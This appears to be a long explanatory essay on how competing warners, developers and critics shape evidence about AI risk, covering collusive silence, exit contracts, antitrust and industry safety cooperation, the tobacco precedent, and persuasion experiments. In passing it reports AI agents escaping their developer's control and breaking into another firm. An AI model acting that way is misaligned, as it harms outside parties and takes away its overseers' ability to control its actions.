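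The political opponents of people who warn about AI risk get much of their money from the AI industry. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. People who suspect Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture will see the gift as more evidence. It also means AI developers and their leaders are funding both sides, so voters who hear two opposed campaigns may not be hearing from anyone outside the industry.

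Individual reassurers can have commercial ties as well. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn about extinction. LeCun isn't worried. He runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander points out. Hanania published his doubts about expert opinion in a post sponsored by Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers. A commercial tie doesn't prove an argument wrong, and neither does a safety group's reliance on donors.

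The reassurers' reasoning is probably more varied than the warners'. Marcus sees no convincing route to extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, and the Trump administration wants to win a race for a technology it considers immensely powerful. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a mistake in one needn't affect the others. For example, Marcus could still be right about extinction even if AI spreads faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

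But they share some evidence. Anyone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can point out that it hasn't caused one yet, and this is one piece of evidence however many people cite it. It is also weak evidence about systems much more capable than today's.

Even forecasters with no obvious stake can make the same mistake, as experts and the best general forecasters did about AI's gold-medal result in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. They may have been responding sensibly to new evidence, but if both had underestimated AI for the same reasons, their earlier agreement was less reassuring than it seemed.

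## What if the senders agree on what to say or withhold?

Forecasters can make the same mistake without speaking to each other, but senders can also coordinate on purpose. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. An agreement about what evidence to share or withhold could do just as much harm, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

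In *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica define the collusive outcome as the one the senders would choose together to maximize their total payoff. Their results also hold if some senders' payoffs count for more than others', for example because a dominant company has more say than a small one.

If the regulator puts the chance of danger at 0.3 and allows every system unless it learns more, two developers who want every system allowed would agree to reveal nothing. The regulator would then allow all 100 systems, 30 of them dangerous. Two safety groups who want every system restricted would agree on the test with a false-alarm rate of 3/7, which leads to 60 restrictions. One group could get the same number alone, so a joint alarm gains them nothing if the regulator knows it is joint. They gain only by presenting it as two separate findings. An open letter with fifty signatures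 is more honest in this respect than fifty posts planned together, because it shows that the signers coordinated.

A warner and a reassurer with exactly opposed interests can both gain from an agreement only if one can pay the other. Suppose a developer gains 10 from every system the regulator allows, and a safety group values every restriction at 1. The regulator allows 70 systems if both test and 100 if both keep quiet, so with silence the developer gains 300 and the group loses 30. Any payment from the developer between 30 and 300 would leave both better off and the regulator worse off. A group that cares about the victims of dangerous systems would probably refuse, but one that needs money might not.

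### Telling an agreement from clear evidence

Senders who all give the same warning may have agreed to do so, or they may have separately examined evidence that supports the same conclusion. If they all say nothing, they may have agreed to withhold bad news, or there may be no bad news. Some observations help to tell these cases apart.

| What to look at | Agreement to withhold | Agreed alarm | Separate judgments of clear evidence |
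|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider repeats the tests | Finds failures that nobody published | Finds less than the senders claimed | Gets about the same results |
| New evidence points the other way | Nobody publishes it | The warnings stay the same | The senders change their statements |
| One sender could gain by contradicting another | It stays quiet | It repeats the common message | It argues over details |
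| Someone leaves | They describe unpublished failures | They say that insiders don't believe the warnings | Their account matches the public one |

Timing is a poor guide to whether senders have coordinated. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat this as the main act of coordination. But all four men had followed the Hugging Face attack in July and might have drawn the same lesson from it without any agreement.

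They weren't entirely separate, though. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. An observer should therefore count the endorsements as fewer than four independent judgments, even if every one was sincere.

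Other observations count against the idea that the alarm was invented. Coxon claims that insiders are more worried than they admit in public, whereas a defector from a publicity campaign would reveal that they were less worried. Altman and Amodei also disagreed in public about whether the companies needed legal permission to cooperate.

The answer may depend on the claim. Outsiders could check that OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but they can't check whether AI will cause extinction, so agreement about extinction is much harder to interpret.

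### Silence without a contract

Companies can also keep quiet about each other without ever discussing it. Suppose two developers each know of an embarrassing failure by the other. Exposing the rival brings a one-time gain of g, perhaps in new customers. The rival then retaliates, which costs the first developer L in every later period. If the developer gives the next period a weight of δ compared with the present one, the retaliation costs it

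δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL ÷ (1 − δ).

Silence lasts if this is at least g, which means the weight δ must be at least g ÷ (g + L). With g = 3 and L = 1, the smallest weight that sustains silence is 0.75. These numbers and the variations in the table are only illustrations.

| Situation | g | L | Smallest δ that sustains silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The rival is about to sell shares, so exposure is worth more | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
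| Both have much worse secrets | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| The rival identifies the source of a leak only half the time | 3 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| The sender has no secrets to protect | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The worse their secrets are, the more easily companies keep quiet about each other. A safety group with nothing to hide is outside such a truce because nobody can retaliate by exposing it. The weight δ also depends on whether the companies expect to go on competing. A patient developer might have a δ of 0.95, but if it thinks there is a 25% chance in each period that someone will win the race for good, its effective weight falls to about 0.71, and in the starting case the companies no longer keep quiet. Companies that believe the race is nearly over therefore have less reason to keep quiet about each other.

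When senders agree to stay silent, the retaliation for speaking can concern a different question. This differs from the silence that arises when senders speak in turn, where each fears that speaking will bring out further evidence on the same question.

Developers don't appear to have a general agreement not to criticize each other. OpenAI and Anthropic published faults in each other's models in 2025, and Anthropic contrasted its own break-ins with OpenAI's in 2026. But these criticisms were fairly mild, and the public would not be able to see an agreement to stay silent about worse failures.

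### Paying witnesses to keep quiet

A company's former employees are among the few outsiders who know what it has withheld. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he left, risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from their promises.

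These terms resemble the developer's payment to the safety group, but they did additional harm because the public didn't know about them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious hidden problem, and that if there is one, each person who leaves the company has a 50% chance of speaking about it when free to do so. Three people leave and say nothing. The observer should lower the estimate to about 5% if all three were free to speak, but leave it at 30% if a contract bound them all. An observer who doesn't know about the contract will lower the estimate to 5% anyway, so the contract falsely reassures the observer as well as silencing the people who left.

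In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements where they concern risk. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden developers of the most advanced models to use contracts or retaliation to stop employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. American securities rules also forbid companies to obstruct anyone, including former staff, who wants to report a possible violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

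The EU's whistleblower directive covers former workers too, and from August 2026 it extends to breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public, though usually only if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

None of these laws clearly protects a post like Coxon's, which gave an opinion about a whole industry rather than reporting a particular breach. Whether someone can say that colleagues are gambling with everyone's lives still depends on what he signed. Confidentiality agreements are also still lawful for most purposes, so a former employee may be free to say that he is worried but not to publish the test results that worried him.

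### Secrets that both sides want to keep

Senders sometimes have a good reason to withhold evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of a confessed terrorist's trial, in which the judge needs to know whether the intelligence service used torture, but both attorneys want to keep that information from a terrorist organisation.

The terrorist organisation must decide how much of its training to devote to resisting torture. If it puts the probability of lawful methods at p, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when the organisation knows the truth. Each attorney receives a payoff of c times this error, because the terrorists' mistakes benefit everyone else. A conviction is also worth 1 to the prosecutor and −1 to the defence attorney. The table gives average payoffs when c is 16 and the prior is 0.3.

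| | Prosecutor | Defence attorney | Judge is right | Terrorists' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 3.36 | 3.36 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Only the prosecutor tests | 3.40 | 3.00 | 70% | 0.20 |
| Least informative equilibrium | 3.10 | 2.90 | 75% | 0.19 |
| Full revelation | 0.30 | −0.30 | 100% | 0 |

The attorneys do best together by revealing nothing, so that is the collusive outcome. It isn't an equilibrium, because the prosecutor can gain 0.04 by running a test that puts the judge's probability of guilt at 0.5, enough to convict, in a fifth of cases and at 0.25 in the rest. The defence attorney would then want to add evidence whenever the probability was 0.5, and the prosecutor would want to respond. Neither has a reason to add more once the probability is 0.25, which happens nine times in ten, or 0.75, which happens the rest of the time. Both attorneys are then worse off than if they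 had revealed nothing, and only an enforceable agreement could have prevented this.

Competition helps the judge in this example, who is right in an extra 5% of cases, but it may harm the public. If a correct verdict is worth 1 and the attorneys' concern about terrorism reflects the true harm, this gain of 0.05 comes with a loss of 0.36. "More informative" means better for anyone who uses the evidence, including the terrorists.

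A closed hearing wouldn't solve the attorneys' problem. Even if the judge learned the truth in private, the terrorists would learn from a conviction that the service had obtained the confession lawfully, and from an acquittal that it hadn't.

Evidence about dangerous AI capabilities is usually easier to divide. A regulator needs to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and how reliably. An attacker gains most from the method, such as the working exploit or the wording that gets past the safeguards. If the regulator restricts the model, attackers learn that it is dangerous and may try to steal it, but they don't learn how to use it. A developer that withholds a test score on security grounds should therefore give a better reason than one that withholds the code for an attack. Anthropic divided its evidence about Claude Mythos Preview in roughly this way.

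Biologists have also tried to separate what to publish from what to withhold. In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board reviewed two studies that had produced bird flu viruses able to spread through the air between ferrets. It recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods, then supported full publication the following spring after seeing revised versions. Even experts who had read both papers found it hard to decide how much an attacker would learn from them.

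Honest secrecy also makes it easier for other developers to hide bad scores. Suppose half of all developers have a genuine security reason to withhold a safety score, whatever the score is, and customers can't tell which ones do. The others can then hide scores below about 41, as in Dye's case, where half the developers had never run an audit. If a trusted outsider could see the evidence and confirm which reasons were genuine, developers without one could no longer use security as an excuse. Government institutes and embedded evaluators could do this, provided they may also say publicly when a security reason is not genuine.

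### What AI developers have agreed to do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could bring out more evidence, because more companies would know about each failure and any of them could publish it. But if members have to keep what they learn confidential, they may tell each other instead of telling the public.

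Lehane defended the talks between developers by comparing them with safety cooperation among airlines. That comparison leaves out an important safeguard, the independent US government board that investigates plane crashes and publishes its findings whether the airlines like them or not.

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a public statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs cite the statement as an early sign of coordination. It is weak evidence of a secret pact, since companies that had already agreed to slow down would need less help from the government. But competitors can also coordinate publicly, by announcing that they would slow down if others did.

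Amodei's essay went further and proposed that the companies coordinate. His plan had three steps, beginning with independent evaluators. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* stresses that he proposed to pace development, not halt it. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver.

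On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. An auditor would be an additional sender if it published its findings, but would tell the public very little if it reported only to the board.

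### How far antitrust law allows cooperation

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint slowdown might count as such an agreement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

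Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that requests for both regulation and an antitrust waiver set off all his alarm bells, because together they could protect the leading companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to letting a few companies write the rules under a waiver, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for a waiver a ruse.

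Accounts of what the companies asked for differ. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that no developer had requested a meeting with his office, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The companies may have gone to other offices, or asked later.

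Woodward also said the administration was considering updating its guidance on cybersecurity. A 2014 policy statement generally allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they don't share plans about prices, output or strategy. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that incident reports and model vulnerabilities fit this approach well, while agreements on release dates or the pace of development don't. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would similarly let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their technology.

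Companies can warn each other about a failure without agreeing on what to tell the public or how fast to develop AI. That distinction is useful to anyone who wants more evidence, but an antitrust waiver for "safety conversations" could blur it, because the same meeting might cover a dangerous flaw, when to disclose it and when to release the next model.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed experts in November, who mostly opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a Supreme Court ruling might prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Guidance would bind only the agencies that issue it, so private plaintiffs could still sue.

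The government has since acted on other matters. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its work on AI. In December the department published guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes (STL.News, *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk*, 2026), but that isn't antitrust guidance. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. That inquiry may still uncover evidence about what the companies knew and chose not to publish.

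### The tobacco companies' joint research body

The best-known agreement to cast doubt on a danger began in December 1953, when the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 the companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, claiming that experts disagreed about the cause of the disease and announcing a joint research committee. The committee paid for real science, but much of it did not address whether cigarettes cause cancer. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

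They also had an informal understanding not to study the biological effects of smoking in their own laboratories. In the late 1960s, a research director at Philip Morris wrote that some rivals seemed to be breaking it. The companies' shared public position ended in 1997, when Liggett, the smallest of the five big companies, admitted that smoking causes cancer and handed over internal documents to settle lawsuits. In terms of the retaliation example, Liggett had a lot to gain from speaking and little business left for the others to damage.

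*Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018) models an industry that can pay for evidence that its product is harmless. Citizens mistakenly give this evidence the same weight as independent science, and the government follows the citizens' beliefs. As scientists become more certain of the harm, the industry spends more on reassurance, until it abruptly stops.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the government regulates once citizens put the chance of harm at 50%, and that each industry study halves the odds they assign to harm. If the science alone would put citizens at 60%, the industry needs one study to prevent regulation. It needs four at 90% and seven at 99%. If regulation would cost the industry as much as five studies, it will pay for one study at 60%, four at 90%, and none at 99%. Heavy spending on reassurance can therefore be a sign that the independent evidence of harm is already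 fairly strong.

In AI, the comparison fits best where developers all want customers to believe that products already on sale are safe enough. A joint research fund could encourage that belief by paying for worthwhile studies of every question except the most awkward one, which is a reason to check which questions the developers' joint bodies fund.

The comparison with cigarette makers fails for the larger argument about AI. Cigarette makers united to deny a danger, whereas several heads of AI companies have publicly said their technology could be catastrophic. The cigarette makers' own scientists also came to accept that smoking caused cancer. Nobody inside an AI company knows whether AI will cause extinction, so Amodei and his colleagues can't be hiding a settled answer, though they may be exaggerating or mistaken.

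Outsiders are worse off with AI in another respect. Epidemiologists could link smoking to cancer by comparing patients and counting deaths, without help from the cigarette companies. They had strong evidence decades before the companies' internal documents came out, and the companies could only dispute it. Nobody can study an unreleased AI model without its developer's help, so a few developers could hide a danger by agreeing to withhold their results.

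## What do real audiences learn from rival senders?

The theorems on rival senders assume a receiver who reads every report, knows who wrote it and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule. But many smokers still believed that experts disagreed after the evidence against cigarettes was public. Economists have tested how well people fit the theorems' assumptions by paying students to guess colours, numbers and the answers to maths problems.

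### Two senders and a coloured ball

In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested a problem close to the regulator's on 197 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. A box held three red balls and seven blue ones. In each of 30 rounds, the computer drew a ball that nobody could see, and a receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly. In the one-sender version, the sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. Red therefore corresponds to danger and the sender to a warner, with a prior probability of danger of 0.3.

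The sender chose one of three detectors. One always showed the true colour, one showed nothing, and a noisy one showed red for every red ball and a fifth of the blue ones. When the noisy detector shows red, there is a 68% chance that the ball is red, so the receiver should guess red. The sender then gets a guess of red in 44% of rounds with the noisy detector and 30% with the accurate one.

In the other version, a second sender earned money when the receiver guessed blue. This sender saw the first sender's detector and its reading, then chose a detector too. Its noisy detector showed blue for every blue ball and for a fifth of the red ones. If the two noisy detectors disagree, the chance of red falls back to 30% and the receiver should guess blue. A first sender who expects this reply should choose the accurate detector, because the noisy one leads to a guess of red in only 24% of rounds.

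| | One sender | Two senders | Theory for two senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sender chose the accurate detector | 25% | 34% | 100% |
| First sender chose the noisy detector | 66% | 48% | 0% |
| Correct guesses possible from the readings | 87.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Correct guesses receivers made | 86% | 93% | 100% |

With a second sender, receivers made half as many mistakes, and the readings closed about two thirds of the gap to full information. Receivers' average earnings from guessing rose from $12.90 to $19.50, but most of the increase came from Wu and Ye raising the prize for a correct guess from 50 cents to 70. At 50 cents per correct guess, the extra accuracy would have been worth about a dollar over the 30 rounds.

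In theory, the threat of a reply is enough to make the first sender honest. In the laboratory, about 73% of the improvement came from the second sender's own readings and 27% from the first sender being more honest. The split was about even once Wu and Ye left out participants who kept choosing the useless detector, perhaps because they hadn't understood the game. A developer may likewise change its own tests very little in response to critics, and the regulator may learn more from the tests that critics run.

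First senders had little reason to give up the noisy detector because their opponents often failed to punish its use. When it showed red, second senders replied with their own noisy detector 56% of the time, revealed the truth 31% of the time and did nothing 14% of the time. Against those replies, the noisy detector would have earned first senders about 57 cents a round and the accurate one 60 cents, even if receivers never made a mistake. In practice, almost a quarter of receivers mistakenly guessed red when two noisy detectors disagreed. Wu and Ye found that first senders earned about the same from either detector.

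The conditions were also easy for receivers. The software ran the detectors and everyone could see how they worked, so no sender could lie about a result. Each receiver had at most two readings and knew which sender had supplied each one.

### Experiments in which senders can lie

Competition helps receivers much less when senders can lie. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024), two senders saw a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender wanted the guess to be positive and the other wanted it negative. Either could misreport the number, at a cost that grew with the size of the lie.

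In theory, these costs let the decision-maker learn the truth even from one sender. Winning the guess was worth 800 points, and each unit of exaggeration cost 8⅓ points, so exaggerating by 96 units cost as much as the prize was worth. If the decision-maker believed the first sender only when it reported 96 or more, that sender would never gain by passing off a negative number as positive.

The 192 students who took part didn't behave this way. Decision-makers guessed wrong 27.8% of the time with one sender and 26.0% of the time with two, a difference that Albertazzi and colleagues don't count as an improvement. When both senders reported the same sign, decision-makers nearly always followed them. When the reports conflicted, they chose almost at random. Each sender spent about as much on lying as a lone sender did, so two senders together spent about twice as much without leaving the decision-maker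 better informed.

Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, found the same when senders spoke in turn and could lie without penalty. A second opinion didn't improve decisions, whether the two advisers' biases were aligned or opposed. Senders exaggerated, but receivers allowed for it and learned more than theory predicts in every version of the game.

In an earlier experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two senders spoke at the same time. Each knew its own bias, but the receiver knew neither. The senders exaggerated more over the rounds, and communication deteriorated. Albertazzi and colleagues nevertheless describe the outcome as close to full revelation. Both descriptions can be right, because a receiver can learn a lot from exaggerated messages if the exaggeration is predictable.

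Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested Battaglini's idea of asking each expert only about the part of a decision on which that expert has no bias. Participants came close to full revelation when the parts were clearly separate, but in more complicated versions they exaggerated and relied on rules of thumb.

Competition also helps receivers when senders can withhold evidence but not fake it. In an experiment by Sheth, rival senders disclosed more than a lone sender and receivers earned more, even though receivers were still too trusting when senders stayed silent. By contrast, Agranov and colleagues (2023) found that sellers who competed for a buyer lied more often, while buyers became more credulous. In most of these results, a second sender helps when something stops both from making things up, and that matters more than how strongly their interests conflict.

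*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested some of the things that might stop audiences from learning from rival senders. In the experiment, 324 students answered multiple-choice maths problems after hearing from two experts who had seen the answers. For each problem, one expert earned 50 cents for every student who got it right, and the other earned 50 cents for every student who got it wrong. The students knew this, but not which expert was which. According to the abstract, competition alone improved decisions. In the detailed results, however, competition tended not to help on average, and the gains came from problems on which both experts told the truth.

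A $1 fine for lying made both experts much more truthful, even though an expert could earn up to $5.50 by misleading a typical group. A $15 fine did not do significantly better, in the statistical sense. A 50% chance that the experimenter would check and correct a statement didn't make experts more honest by itself, but it did when those caught lying also lost $1. These results favour modest, dependable penalties for false safety claims over severe ones that regulators seldom impose.

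Students also did better when the experts had to give reasons and could answer each other, although the hostile expert still lied every time. Reasons contain steps that a student can check, unlike a bare "a" or "b". *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that rival testimony alone didn't bring less skilled students up to the level of more skilled ones. The people who most need expert advice may therefore gain least from hearing two experts contradict each other.

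### Drowning out the other side

The receiver in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model reads everything, but real people may not if it costs them something. In an experiment that Boudreau and McCubbins describe, 97% of participants chose to hear other people's information when it was free, 50% when there was a small charge, and 4% when the charge was larger.

Suppose 30 of 100 systems are dangerous, and a safety group publishes a decisive report on each of the 30. The developer never disputes a report, but publishes 100 harmless documents alongside each one. The regulator has time to read ten documents per system and can't tell in advance which matters, so it has about a 10% chance of finding each report. It restricts three dangerous systems and allows the other 27. When it finds no report on a system, its estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous falls only from 30% to about 28%, because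 it knows how little it has read. Even a perfectly rational regulator therefore learns little about most systems, although the published documents show which ones are dangerous.

Senders can cause this congestion without meaning to. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, mention academics who tried to advise their governments during the COVID-19 pandemic but found there was too much advice for anyone to hear them. Similarly, if hundreds of people comment on a resignation from an AI company in one week, a careful technical report released that week could go unnoticed.

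### Not knowing who spoke

A sender can also spoil a rival's evidence when the audience has plenty of time. In *Babel*, a University of Southampton discussion paper, Kwiek (2025) studies audiences who can't match claims to the people who made them. Each sender designs a test, as in Bayesian persuasion, and the receiver sees one sender's result, picked at random. The receiver knows how each test was designed and how likely each sender was to be picked, but not whose result it is. Kwiek has in mind anonymous accounts, gossip, bots and AI-driven news aggregators that blend their sources.

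An example with Kwiek's formulas shows the damage. Half of 100 systems are dangerous. The regulator allows a system freely if its posterior is 0.4 or lower, bans it at 0.6 or higher and requires safeguards in between. The developer cares only about free release and the safety group only about bans. The regulator is equally likely to hear from either. In equilibrium, they choose these tests:

| | Alarm | Clear |
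|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 10 dangerous | 40 dangerous, 50 safe |
| Safety group's test | 50 dangerous, 40 safe | 10 safe |
| What the regulator hears, on average | 30 dangerous, 20 safe | 20 dangerous, 30 safe |

An alarm from the developer would prove that a system was dangerous, and an all-clear from the safety group would prove that it was safe. But the regulator can't use either fact without knowing who sent the message. The chance of danger is 60% after an alarm and 40% after an all-clear, so its best guess is right 60 times in 100. The regulator would have learned more from either sender alone. The safety group, for instance, would have cleared 17 of every 100 systems, all of them safe, and sounded the alarm for the rest. The regulator's best guess would then have been right 67 times in 100.

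The loss grows as the two senders' interests become more directly opposed. If both of the regulator's thresholds move towards its prior, its posteriors move there too, and in the limit the regulator learns nothing. Named senders with exactly opposed interests would reveal everything. But the two models differ in more than anonymity, since Kwiek's receiver hears only one result while Gentzkow and Kamenica's sees them all.

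An honest sender can sometimes overcome the noise. The regulator in the earlier example has a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 for restricting a system. Suppose some anonymous accounts raise the alarm about every system, because they want only to keep a reporting rule that the regulator would drop if its estimate fell below 0.2. If they supply a fifth of the messages the regulator receives, the safety group can keep alarms exactly as convincing as before by cutting its own false alarms from 30 safe systems to 20. This works until the accounts supply three sevenths of the messages. Beyond that, even a perfect test from the safety group can't make an unsigned alarm persuasive.

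A debate that looks unbalanced may therefore inform people better than one that looks fair. In the example with the accounts, one side adds only noise, but the regulator loses nothing as long as it hears the other side often enough. In the example with the developer, both sides contribute real evidence, yet the regulator is worse off than if it heard only one. Kwiek concludes that removing anonymity is safer than having a moderator enforce balance, since a moderator can abuse that power. He contrasts a referendum campaign, where many claims have no clear author, with a citizens' assembly that questions named experts.

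The model allows only two messages and assumes that an alarm never means good news. If senders could reverse the meaning of their messages, a sender heard at least half the time could cancel out everything its opponent revealed. There might also be no stable outcome when one sender wants to inform and the other wants to confuse. But the basic mechanism doesn't depend on these assumptions. Readers judge a warning partly by whether the speaker had something to lose by giving it, and a summary that says only "experts warn" leaves that information out.

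### Following a single source

Many people deal with too much advice by choosing one person to trust. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that this can produce more information than listening to everyone. In their model, senders compete to be chosen. Each commits to a test, and the receiver compares the tests, picks one sender and hears only that sender's result. If each sender has any chance of wanting the same action as the receiver, the receiver learns everything it needs in every equilibrium, even with only two senders.

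In their example, two experts advise a policymaker on a policy that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each expert has a 10% chance of being unbiased, and otherwise wants the policy whatever its merits. The policymaker doesn't know whether either expert is biased.

| How the policymaker takes advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Only one expert exists | 55% |
| It hears both experts | 59.5% in one equilibrium |
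| It chooses one of the two | 100% |

A biased expert has no reason to be more candid when the policymaker listens to both experts. If the other expert is also biased, the two already get the policy they want, and if the other is unbiased, that expert's candid report is enough to stop a bad policy. When the policymaker will listen to only one expert, each wants to be chosen. An expert can copy its rival's test and make it slightly more useful in cases where the expert and the policymaker agree. The rival can do the same, and the two keep improving on each other's tests until the advice is completely reliable.

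The result doesn't hold if the experts are certain to share the same bias, because both can offer the same self-serving test and the policymaker gains nothing by choosing between them. The result also depends on why the receiver prefers one source to another. A government that hires an AI evaluator can compare the candidates' methods and pick the most informative, so the candidates have a reason to compete on quality. The developers who now choose most of their own evaluators don't have the same reason to prefer the most revealing test.

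Ordinary readers probably don't choose this way either. Albertazzi and colleagues cite a model by Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) in which readers like news that confirms what they already believe. In that model, competition doesn't necessarily make such readers better informed, though it does help conscientious readers who read several outlets. Someone who follows Hubinger because they already fear AI, or Marcus because they already doubt the danger, gives neither of them a reason to be more informative.

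### How people respond to warnings about AI

Some critics fear that warnings of extinction are drowning out other concerns about AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them more than catastrophe did.

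The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry to share out, but weaker evidence about institutions. A survey participant can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but extinction could still crowd out other subjects on a newspaper's front page or in a legislature's limited days. The experiments also varied what the headlines said about AI rather than who issued the warning, so they don't show whether people believe a developer more readily than a professor.

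Surveys of trust suggest that an audience's response could depend on who is speaking. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. People had most confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI, while about a third had little or no confidence in governments and companies. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and a similar share doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts surveyed shared each doubt.

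Both surveys came before the dispute of September 2026, so they describe the audience that heard Coxon and Amodei but not how it reacted. They also measured whether people trusted institutions to handle AI well, which is different from whether people believe what those institutions say. Low trust in AI companies is a good reason to discount a reassuring system card, but a weaker reason to doubt an admission that damages the company, such as that its agents broke into another firm. It is less clear how low trust should affect a warning about future AI, since some listeners take it as an admission and others as advertising.

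### Insiders and critics in the press

Critics of the industry complain that journalists treat its insiders as authorities and give sceptics a token quotation near the end. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) supports part of this complaint. It examined how six British news outlets covered AI in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

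That was more than four years before ChatGPT, when most industry sources had products to promote. So the study is better evidence that companies determine what the press covers than that the press favours warnings of extinction. An insider who warns about AI, like Coxon, also depends on journalists in a way that a company with a publicity department doesn't.

Giving each side equal space would not necessarily be fairer. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied American newspaper coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although climate scientists largely agreed that human activity was contributing. Readers could easily have concluded that the evidence was evenly divided. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction, so the case for hearing several views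 is stronger, but the number of quotations is still a poor guide to how good the arguments are.

Marcus accepts Coxon's account of what staff at AI companies believe, but does not consider Coxon an authority on extinction. An article that relies on Coxon for both and then quotes one sceptic gives too little space to the sceptic's view on extinction.

The students in Boudreau and McCubbins' experiment learned little from two conflicting answers and more from an exchange of reasons. A short dissenting quotation in an article is close to an answer without reasons. Readers would probably learn more if the article printed the critic's main argument and the insider's reply, even if it quoted fewer people.
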